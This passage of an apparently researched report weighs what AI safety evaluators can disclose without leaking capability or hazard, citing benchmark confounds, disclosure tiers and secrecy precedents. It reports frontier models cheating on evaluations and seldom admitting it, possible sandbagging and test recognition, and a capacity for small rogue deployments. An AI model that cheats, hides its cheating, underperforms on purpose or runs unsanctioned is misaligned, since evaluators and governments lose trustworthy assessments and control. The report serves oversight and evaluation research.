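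METR's remaining objections were largely about capability. Anthropic had made two inability claims: that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and that it had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. METR was uncertain about the first, and said Anthropic had given very limited evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously. The main evidence was a small survey of employees. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A recipient who accepts that a model behaves well must also accept that it isn't capable enough to fake good behaviour.

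METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge. The summary gives this finding for AI companies in general, so it could not help a thief choose which company to steal from or help a recipient decide whether to admit one company's model.

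### Security and procedures

A developer can claim that its weights are secure without sharing capability test results. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever steals them has the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that countries could agree on standards for protecting weights and on ways for outsiders to check the protection without seeing the weights. The developer would keep its specific security measures confidential. The recipient of the claim would learn which standard the developer met and who checked, but couldn't spot a weakness that the inspector had missed.

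Statements about security can still reveal capability, because a sensible developer guards its most dangerous models best. If a government reports unusually strict protection for one model, rivals will guess that the model is unusually dangerous. Holding every frontier model to the same standard would prevent this inference, but would cost more. Security also only protects against theft, so authorised customers can still misuse even a well-protected model.

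Claims about a developer's procedures reveal the least. In the safeguards example, the developer promises not to release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold, to keep testing the safeguards after release, and to strengthen them or restrict access before the risk passes the threshold. It allows a month for corrections. A recipient could read these promises in full, and an auditor could check that staff kept them. But a developer who follows a good procedure can still badly misjudge the risk.

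### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published recommendations for sharing the evidence from biological tests. They cover 18 items in three tiers: public disclosure, disclosure within trusted networks, and private disclosure to those responsible for guarding against the risk. The last column shows which items the Forum says may belong in a different tier depending on the results.

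| Tier | Item | Recommendation | Depends on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it clearly | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field, and perhaps the sub-field | No |
| Public | High-level methods | Give the type of test and some detail of its content | No |
| Public | Public benchmark methods | Report in full | No |
| Public | Participant profile | Describe expertise and experience with the model | No |
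| Public | Models tested | Name them, without drawing attention to vulnerable ones | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Give harmless ones | Yes |
| Public | Analysis methodology | Explain how the evaluator calculated the results | Yes |
| Public | Key findings | Give accuracy and general risk level | Yes |
| Public | Public benchmark results | Report in full | No |
| Public | Study limitations | Admit bias, weak statistics and similar problems | No |
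| Trusted | Full threat models | Share less if the threat is very large | Yes |
| Trusted | In-depth methods | Describe new or sensitive test designs | No |
| Trusted | Detailed analysis | Explain what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
| Trusted | Model enhancements | Describe elicitation techniques | Yes |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities | Share more widely once fixed, or after a set time | Yes |
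| Private | Training data | Withhold data that improves biology scores | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Share only with those who need them for decisions | No |

The Forum reports that some experts want more openness about every item when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The details are less hazardous in this case because the evaluator has already checked that the capability is absent, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, however, researchers may publish only high-level information, such as the overall risk level, and keep most of the potentially harmful details private.

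Experts also disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation techniques. Many wanted them to, but others feared that this would help people misuse models. The Forum suggests that evaluators could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools. The hours would be especially useful for supporting an inability claim, since they show how hard the evaluator tried without revealing how well the model did.

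### When silence gives the answer away

If evaluators publish details about safe models and withhold them about dangerous ones, readers can often infer the verdict from whether details are missing. Suppose, as before, that 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Evaluators withhold details for 90% of the dangerous models (270) and, to protect trade secrets, for 10% of the safe ones (70). A model with missing details then has a 79% chance of being dangerous, compared with less than 5% for a model with a full report.

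This does little harm if the government was going to announce the verdict anyway, but omitting a detail can reveal more than the verdict does. The Forum notes that some groups may want to keep the sub-field private because of their results. If a developer normally specifies virology and this time says only "biology", a careful reader will suspect that the model did well at virology. Leaving out the model's name suggests that it has a weakness somebody could exploit.

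Evaluators could keep omissions from suggesting danger by withholding the same details whether a model is safe or dangerous. If they withheld details for 90% of safe models, as they do for dangerous ones, the chance that a model with missing details is dangerous would stay at 30%. But the public would then lose details about safe models, for which some experts want the most openness.

A fixed reporting format such as STREAM might help. STREAM has 28 criteria for what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark. Developers can leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement about them. This gives readers some assurance that an outsider has seen the evidence. But developers still decide case by case what is sensitive, so leaving out a score can still hint at what it was, even if an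 institute's statement replaces it.

A reporting format can make the problem worse by making gaps easier to see. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found seven criteria that none of them met. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have proved the developer's conclusions wrong. As long as every developer leaves these out, a reader can't infer much from their absence. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, a difference that could easily come from inconsistency rather than concealment. If all developers followed the format closely, any remaining gap would be more suspicious.

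A fixed format would work better if evaluators decided what to withhold before they ran the test. Twenty of STREAM's criteria concern the threat, the design of the test, elicitation and the comparison group, and evaluators could address most of them beforehand. The other eight concern the model's performance and what it means. If evaluators always reported those eight only to the independent body, leaving them out of the public report would reveal nothing. The arrangement would be fragile, though, because a developer with a reassuringly low score would be tempted to publish it, and readers would then suspect every developer that did not.

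### Sharing with rivals and allies

Bucknall and colleagues consider which kinds of AI safety research rival states could do together. They rate four areas by several risks, including the risk of exposing sensitive information:

- Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of AI incidents, carry minimal risk because they mostly write down what everyone already knows.
- Methods of verification carry minimal to moderate risk, since developing them might require details of each side's hardware.
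- Shared infrastructure carries moderate risk because it may build on sensitive national systems.
- Evaluations also carry moderate risk, since tests for weapons or cyberattacks can require specialist knowledge that a state would not want to pass on.

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as less risky than evaluation partly because it can be limited to checking a claim both sides already know about, while an evaluation uncovers something new. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluations can also reveal elicitation techniques. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, so a rival who learns such a technique from a safety test can use it to improve the performance of its own models. The ratings are for joint research, and a state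 might well be more cautious about results for a particular model.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information that the British and American AI safety institutes could give to an international network of similar bodies. The criteria are whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak could help others build more capable AI or harm national security. The easiest cases, which Thurnherr calls "no brainers", are lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software and definitions of AI incidents. A "gray area" includes unfinished research, detailed test methods, capability forecasts and test results for models already in use. The "high trust" category covers reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, early access to models, proprietary information such as weights, and test results for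 unreleased models. The institutes would not share these with the network by default, but might share them with particular allies.

A test result becomes easier to share once the developer releases the model, but that may be too late for a recipient deciding whether to admit the model.

### Whether capability levels need hiding at all

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what AI can do makes the world safer. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. Christiano wanted the group to publish more of its tasks, results and observations about the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents.

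The main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. Developers who think their models are weak will take too few precautions, and governments respond largely to what AI can do. Even a cautious developer can fail by wrongly assuming, for example, that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

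Sharing impressive results can attract investment and so speed up AI. Christiano expected this effect to be fairly small, since the people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do. Early investment also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, when time would be more valuable because researchers could study more powerful systems. Overall, his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

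That estimate mainly concerns the risk of AI taking over, and it leaves out the harm from a rival state using the results to decide what to steal. Thurnherr takes this kind of harm more seriously, warning that estimates of how useful a model is for a particular misuse could give malicious actors a reason to seek unauthorised access. Leaked results could also lead competitors to research directions they would not have thought promising. McCaslin and colleagues are closer to Christiano, arguing that thorough reporting helps governments avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and gives outsiders time to prepare. Neither Thurnherr nor McCaslin and colleagues give a figure comparable to Christiano's.

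The disagreement matters less once a model is publicly available, because outsiders can test it, as SecureBio did with o3 and o1. Keeping capability levels secret works mainly for models that are unreleased or available to only a few customers, and people who receive a safety claim about those models have little other evidence to go on.

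## What experiments show about judging a result without its methods

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a government shouldn't rely on a test result without knowing how the assessor got it, because the same model can do well or badly on the same test depending on how the assessor runs it. But many of the details a careful reader would ask for, such as time limits and the number of people involved, are of little use to a thief or a rival.

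### One model, several scores

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can use in its answer. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only this limit on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 19.5% with a limit of 192 tokens and 78.0% with a limit of 768. The lower limit cut it off before it had finished its reasoning.

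The limit also changed whether further training seemed to help. Further training appeared to improve a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 1.0% to 14.0% under the short limit, but to worsen it from 24.0% to 14.5% under the longer one. This matters because further training is a common elicitation method.

A 192-token limit is unrealistically low for assessing a frontier model, but much larger limits also lower scores on harder tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. Extra tokens added only 0.3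 points on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark, so a recipient can't correct every score by the same amount.

On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A verdict that one of them was below a danger threshold would hold only at that budget. Someone who stole the model and spent more on running it might get better results. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so an assessor that never raises its limit may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

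Letting a model submit several answers also raised its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. The assessor has to decide which version is closer to real misuse. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, but a novice following bad laboratory advice might not discover the mistake for weeks.

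The scaffold, a program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, can matter even more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus on the same tasks with different scaffolds. Opus got 56% of the harder tasks right with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best. If two governments tested two models with different scaffolds, a recipient could easily mistake a difference between the scaffolds for a difference between the models. Tests of safe behaviour have a similar problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models and found that a scaffold's effect depended on the benchmark.

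An assessor can disclose the token limit, the number of attempts and whether the model had tools without revealing how well the model performed, but the best scaffold is as sensitive as any other elicitation technique. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to also report performance across a range of computing budgets, which would show a rival how capable the model is and how much computing power it needs to reach that level. As a compromise, the assessor could disclose only whether the score had stopped rising by the end of the test. The recipient would then know whether the assessor had come close to the model's limit with that method, although if the score was still rising, a rival would learn that the model could do better.

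### Models that recognise a test

More tokens and better software help a test measure a model's capabilities only if the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it might deliberately underperform (sandbag), which AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns could lead to incorrect safety assessments.

METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment during an evaluation in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests, but the testing organisation Apollo raised the concern that this might have been because the model knew they were tests (cited in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A summary score would not help outsiders tell the difference, but Charnock and colleagues think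 that full reports and transcripts could.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI could also catch something worse. If a future model seemed to behave much better, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that determining whether a clean result reflects good behaviour or hidden bad behaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

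The recipient needs to know whether the assessor looked for this problem and what access it had. The checks themselves are sensitive because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to.

### Models that cheat

A model can also get a better score than it deserves by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task or against its rules. Every model AISI checked in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each.

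| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI counted cheating attempts with an AI monitor, which may have missed some. Its staff also read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results. If nobody had checked, cheating could have raised GPT-5.4's score by up to 14 points.

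Asking the model what it did is an unreliable check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. A faulty set-up made one test impossible to solve, and a model tried to cheat on it so persistently that it set off a security alert at AISI.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of how much the treatment of cheating can matter, because the same data gave three very different results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

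| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a government had set its danger threshold at 50 hours, the model would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under the other two.

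METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on long-term trends and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but someone who heard only the conclusion would probably assume it came from METR's own measurements.

An assessor can explain in two sentences how it counted cheating and whether people read the transcripts, and neither fact helps anyone misuse a model. Describing how the model cheated is riskier because it can expose weaknesses in the test or help a hacker.

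### The luck of the draw

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. In ISED's example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better.

Suppose the danger threshold is 85%. The model that scored 83% has passed, but its success rate on similar questions could easily be above 85%. The assessor would need about 1,200 questions, with the same share answered correctly, to bring the top of the confidence interval below the threshold.

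The recipient therefore needs to know the number of questions, which reveals nothing about the model, but may not need the score. The assessor could promise to issue a pass only when the whole interval lies below the threshold, which on a 100-question test means a score of 78 or less. This rule would make a pass much more convincing and leak only a little more information, since a rival who knows the rule learns that the score was at most 78 instead of at most 84.

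The interval covers only this kind of error, however. It would not have warned anyone that Qwen3.5-4B was running out of tokens.

### Two trials with human participants

The result of an uplift trial depends on the participants as well as the model, so a reader needs to know more about the design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited. Novices worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models and the internet (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

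The main result was no significant benefit from AI, but Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a government with a danger threshold of 2, like the one for soufflés, this result would suggest that the models fall below it but wouldn't rule out that they reach it.

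Other details affect how widely the result applies. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain the weak effect. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models spot what was going wrong. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers thinks such trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, partly because people are slow to learn how to use it. The date also matters, because four new frontier models came out during the trial.

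Nearly all of these facts are harmless. The success rates reveal a capability level, but the results for individual steps are the most hazardous. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages monitored. With a real pathogen, a breakdown like this would reveal the steps at which AI provides uplift. Hong and colleagues published theirs after an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. A government that had tested a real route to a weapon would have much less freedom to publish such results.

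A second trial, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Its headline result was very different from the first trial's. The paper reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. A recipient whose threshold was a fourfold rise in accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had been met, unless they knew which ratio the researchers had used.

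Ten of the 57 participants, all without a technical background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one each. The results for six of the eight sets of tasks therefore come from only ten people, which is easy to miss in a summary.

On one of the eight tasks, the group without AI did slightly better, scoring 0.582 to 0.534. The researchers had given both groups, but not the models, a published paper that contained much of what they needed. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The paper had probably already given both groups most of the help they needed, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that AI is no help with such tasks. In a classified trial, a government could disclose that participants had a paper without naming it.

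Zhang and colleagues left out operational details that could help with misuse and reported mainly aggregated results. Readers can still learn enough about the design to see its weaknesses.

The two trials used different proxies, so their results don't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and recommends separate results for different groups of users. A state with its own specialists may gain proportionally less than a novice, but even a small gain by the state could matter more. Yet decision-makers commonly rely on uplift trials without a clear idea of where the results stop applying, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

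A reader must also know what the comparison group had. In both trials it had the internet without AI. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer of a model called Beam compared it with an existing AI model, Kimi K3. This measures how much risk Beam adds to a world that already has Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 were dangerous, Beam could be just as dangerous and show no uplift. The word "uplift" can also cause confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, rather than improvements in what people can do.

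### What evaluators should report

ISED wants evaluators to be as open as they safely can, and sets a minimum for what they should report:

- the purpose of the test and the uses to which it applies
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

An evaluator could meet this minimum without publishing a transcript or a real test question. ISED would withhold jailbreak findings, much of the test set, and any test material that contains dangerous information. Evaluators could instead explain how they wrote and checked the dangerous questions, and perhaps include some invented examples.

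Conflicts of interest matter especially when an evaluator depends on a developer for access. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. It cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Recipients of any verdict would want to know about such an arrangement, and disclosing it would reveal nothing about the model.

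Reporting often falls short of ISED's minimum. In uplift studies, researchers often leave out the model version, the prompts and departures from their original plan, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which offers 33 guidelines. STREAM, which is for benchmarks, doesn't cover uplift studies.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of company reports, finding that most AI companies reported tests of a model either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. OpenAI's report on o1 included both. Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with Llama 3.1, but gave readers no results from which to judge that conclusion.

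Bowen and colleagues tested four models, and their results show why both kinds of test matter. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on chemistry knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The experiment was only a demonstration, since the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and chose their thresholds arbitrarily.

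At a minimum, these critics want companies to disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. They suggest that companies also consider publishing the raw scores, but they don't insist on it. A developer could come close to this minimum by giving two pass-or-fail verdicts, one for the model with safeguards and one for the model without. But if the model failed without safeguards, thieves would know which model to steal, as they would after any fail.

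### How much access the assessor had

Outside evaluators can miss a danger because the developer didn't give them enough access or time. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for these evaluators, based partly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers, including from versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
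| AL2 | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its words | Substantial | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability |

Deeper access should lower the false-clear rate, because the assessor can look for dangers that don't show up in ordinary answers. More time can't fully replace deeper access, since some hidden flaws are very hard to find without seeing inside the model. Evaluators often lack both. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with full internal access.

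An assessor could add its access level to its verdict in a few words. But if developers grant deeper access mainly for more capable models, the level will be a clue to capability, as unusually strict security is, unless every frontier model gets the same level. The level also doesn't show how the assessor used its access, since an assessor with AL3 access might spend the whole month asking ordinary questions.

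### Which details a recipient needs

A competent outsider could not safely rely on any of these results without knowing something about the method. Much of what the outsider needs is harmless:

- the exact model version and whether its safeguards were on
- the token limit, the number of attempts and the kinds of tools allowed
- the number of questions or participants, and the statistical rule for a pass
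- what the comparison group had
- how the assessor counted cheating, and whether people read the transcripts
- the assessor's access, time and conflicts of interest

Other details are just as necessary for checking a verdict but are sensitive. For each, the assessor could share something less revealing, but the recipient would have to take more on trust.

| Sensitive detail | What it could give away | What the assessor could share instead |
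|---|---|---|
| Scores and success rates | The capability level | Whether the whole interval lies below the threshold |
| Scores at different token limits | The capability level and the cost of reaching it | Whether the score was still rising at the end |
| Prompts, scaffolds and training methods | Ways to improve a rival's model | The time and computing power spent |
| Results for each step of a dangerous task | The uplift pathway | One overall finding for each group of users |
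| Transcripts | The uplift pathway and ways past safeguards | Who read them, and what they were looking for |
| Test questions and answers | Dangerous knowledge, and a way to train for the test | How experts wrote and checked them |

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are similar, but the public tier includes accuracy figures, which a government worried about a rival state might not want to publish.

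The harmless details are more useful for exposing a bad test than for confirming a good one. Anyone who knew about the 192-token limit would have distrusted Qwen3.5-4B's score of 19.5%. But a recipient who learns that an assessor allowed 50 million tokens still can't tell whether the assessor used a good scaffold, and the choice of scaffold changed Opus's score by 28 points.

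## Scientific results announced without their dangerous details

Scientists outside AI have also tried to announce findings while hiding the details. In three cases, outsiders later worked out or obtained those details, so we can check how well the secret was kept and whether the announcement was right. In 2026, Google hid a design for breaking widely used cryptography. In 2011, a US advisory board wanted two journals to hide how to make bird flu spread through the air, and in 2013, Californian researchers hid the gene sequence of a new botulinum toxin.

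### Google's hidden circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic and electronic passports. Each user has a secret number called a private key and a public key that anyone can see. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one yet. Researchers estimate how large it would have to be, which helps people judge how soon they need to switch to safer cryptography.

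*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) cut that estimate nearly 20-fold, to under half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Such a machine could break a key in about nine minutes. The Google team had always published its circuits, the sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out. This time it withheld them because it feared somebody would use them as a blueprint.

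The team still wanted people to believe the numbers. If users overestimate the resources an attack requires, they may put off switching. An alarming but unsupported estimate could also damage the confidence on which cryptocurrencies depend for their value. The team therefore used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other researchers to do the same.

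The proof concerns point addition, a calculation that accounts for most of the work in the attack. The team claimed to have a circuit for it that needs at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each made of hundreds of physical ones) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the costly operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The proof has five steps:

1. The team publishes a hash of the secret circuit. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and any change to the circuit would change it, so the team can't substitute a different circuit later.
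2. A program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random test inputs. The team can't choose easy ones.
3. The program runs the circuit on every input and checks the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only quantum operations that are easy to simulate.
4. The program counts the qubits and costly gates, and stops if either number is above its cap.
5. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine records the whole run and turns it into a short proof, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

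Shor's algorithm still works if point addition occasionally goes wrong, so the team only had to show that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time. A less accurate circuit would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing all 9,024 tests, which is less than one in 10³⁹. For 95% confidence, as with planted models, 299 tests would have been enough. The team needed far more because a cheat could make trivial changes to a faulty circuit, getting a new set of inputs each time, until one set contained no failures.

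The whole attack takes 28 point additions, each with about 200,000 extra gates for table lookups. The total is roughly 81 million resource-intensive gates, within the 90 million that the team announced. Babbush and colleagues concede that their proof reveals a few design choices, but these were already common in earlier work.

### A forged proof

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* came out two weeks later. Google's own software had accepted the software security company's proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, half as many total operations as Google's, and no resource-intensive gates.

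The company had found bugs in the program that tests circuits, not a better circuit. One bug let it disguise the resource-intensive gates so that the program counted none of them, although the circuit used almost six million. Another let it reset a qubit to zero in a way that the laws of quantum computing don't allow, which made the circuit much easier to design. A forger trying to fool people would have claimed a believable number of gates instead of zero.

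Google has since fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they don't affect Google's scientific claims. But before the fix, someone without a good circuit could have produced an equally convincing proof. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. If a government kept its checking program secret, bugs in the program would probably go unfixed.

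### How long the secret lasted

About two months after Google's announcement, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave complete designs for circuits that use slightly more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer resource-intensive gates.

Other people soon improved on Google's circuit in an open contest, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people and their AI agents worked on a point-addition circuit and posted every advance on a public leaderboard. A circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of resource-intensive gates, and by 26 July 2026 the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest's task was somewhat easier than Google's, but a version adapted to the full attack still used fewer qubits and gates. Counting rules differ slightly between the sources,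 so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Costly gates | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Secret |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Secret |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Public |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Public |
| Contest circuit, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Public |

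Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, wasn't surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney congratulates Schrottenloher, admits that the team hadn't expected the secret to last the year, and gives three reasons why this kind of disclosure will fail again.

One problem is that announcing a secret solution makes people want to find it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. Another is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. The mathematician George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Criminals and hostile states can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly."

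The two months are weaker evidence than they look, because Google had already published the key idea. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) described a way to save qubits in a different quantum algorithm, and the same method works for the multiplication that dominates point addition. Gidney, a co-author, knew that anybody could combine the papers, and Schrottenloher did. The contest circuits also build on the idea. The case therefore shows how quickly an expert could combine published ideas, and a secret with no published parts might have lasted much longer. Nobody has reported extracting anything from the proof itself.

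The earlier paper also offers some support for Gidney's second reason. The idea had been public for about five months before the announcement, and an outsider matched Google's circuits within two months after it. But other researchers were already close. Trail of Bits mentions a related design that another team published days after Google's paper, probably too soon to have been a response. One case isn't enough to determine how much the announcement helped.

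Gidney also argues that keeping one improvement secret means keeping others secret, because different circuits use the same adders and multipliers. An AI institute has a similar problem if it publishes its testing methods but withholds a result they produced. Somebody could apply the methods to another model and find much the same thing.

Even so, the first two reasons don't show that open publication is safer, because it also attracts attention and reveals the solution immediately. Gidney's argument is really that secrecy gains too little time to justify the burden on other researchers. Two months hardly matter when nobody has a computer that could run the attack, but they could matter a great deal if an AI model had found flaws in hospital software. According to Trail of Bits, the usual practice is to wait 30 days between releasing a patch and publishing the details, and two months might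 be long enough to write the patch as well. If a government found a new way to make a pathogen, there would be no patch to wait for.

### Knowing that something is possible

An AI safety verdict can spread the same kind of knowledge as Google's announcement. If a government reports that a model can help novices make a dangerous pathogen, people who had assumed AI was useless for this have a reason to try, perhaps with another model. Withholding the scores and transcripts does not prevent this, because the verdict alone reveals that AI can help.

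A pass is much safer to announce, since it gives nobody a reason to think a solution exists. A safeguards claim is somewhere in between, since it reveals that the unprotected model can cause harm.

Gidney's warning about threats is also more serious for AI. He thought it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof if the necessary quantum computers already existed. A government that announces a dangerous AI model is already in the equivalent position, because a thief who gets the weights can use them immediately.

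### Bird flu without the recipe

In late 2011, two laboratories were preparing to publish ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. More than half of the few people known to have caught the virus had died, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had submitted one to *Nature*.

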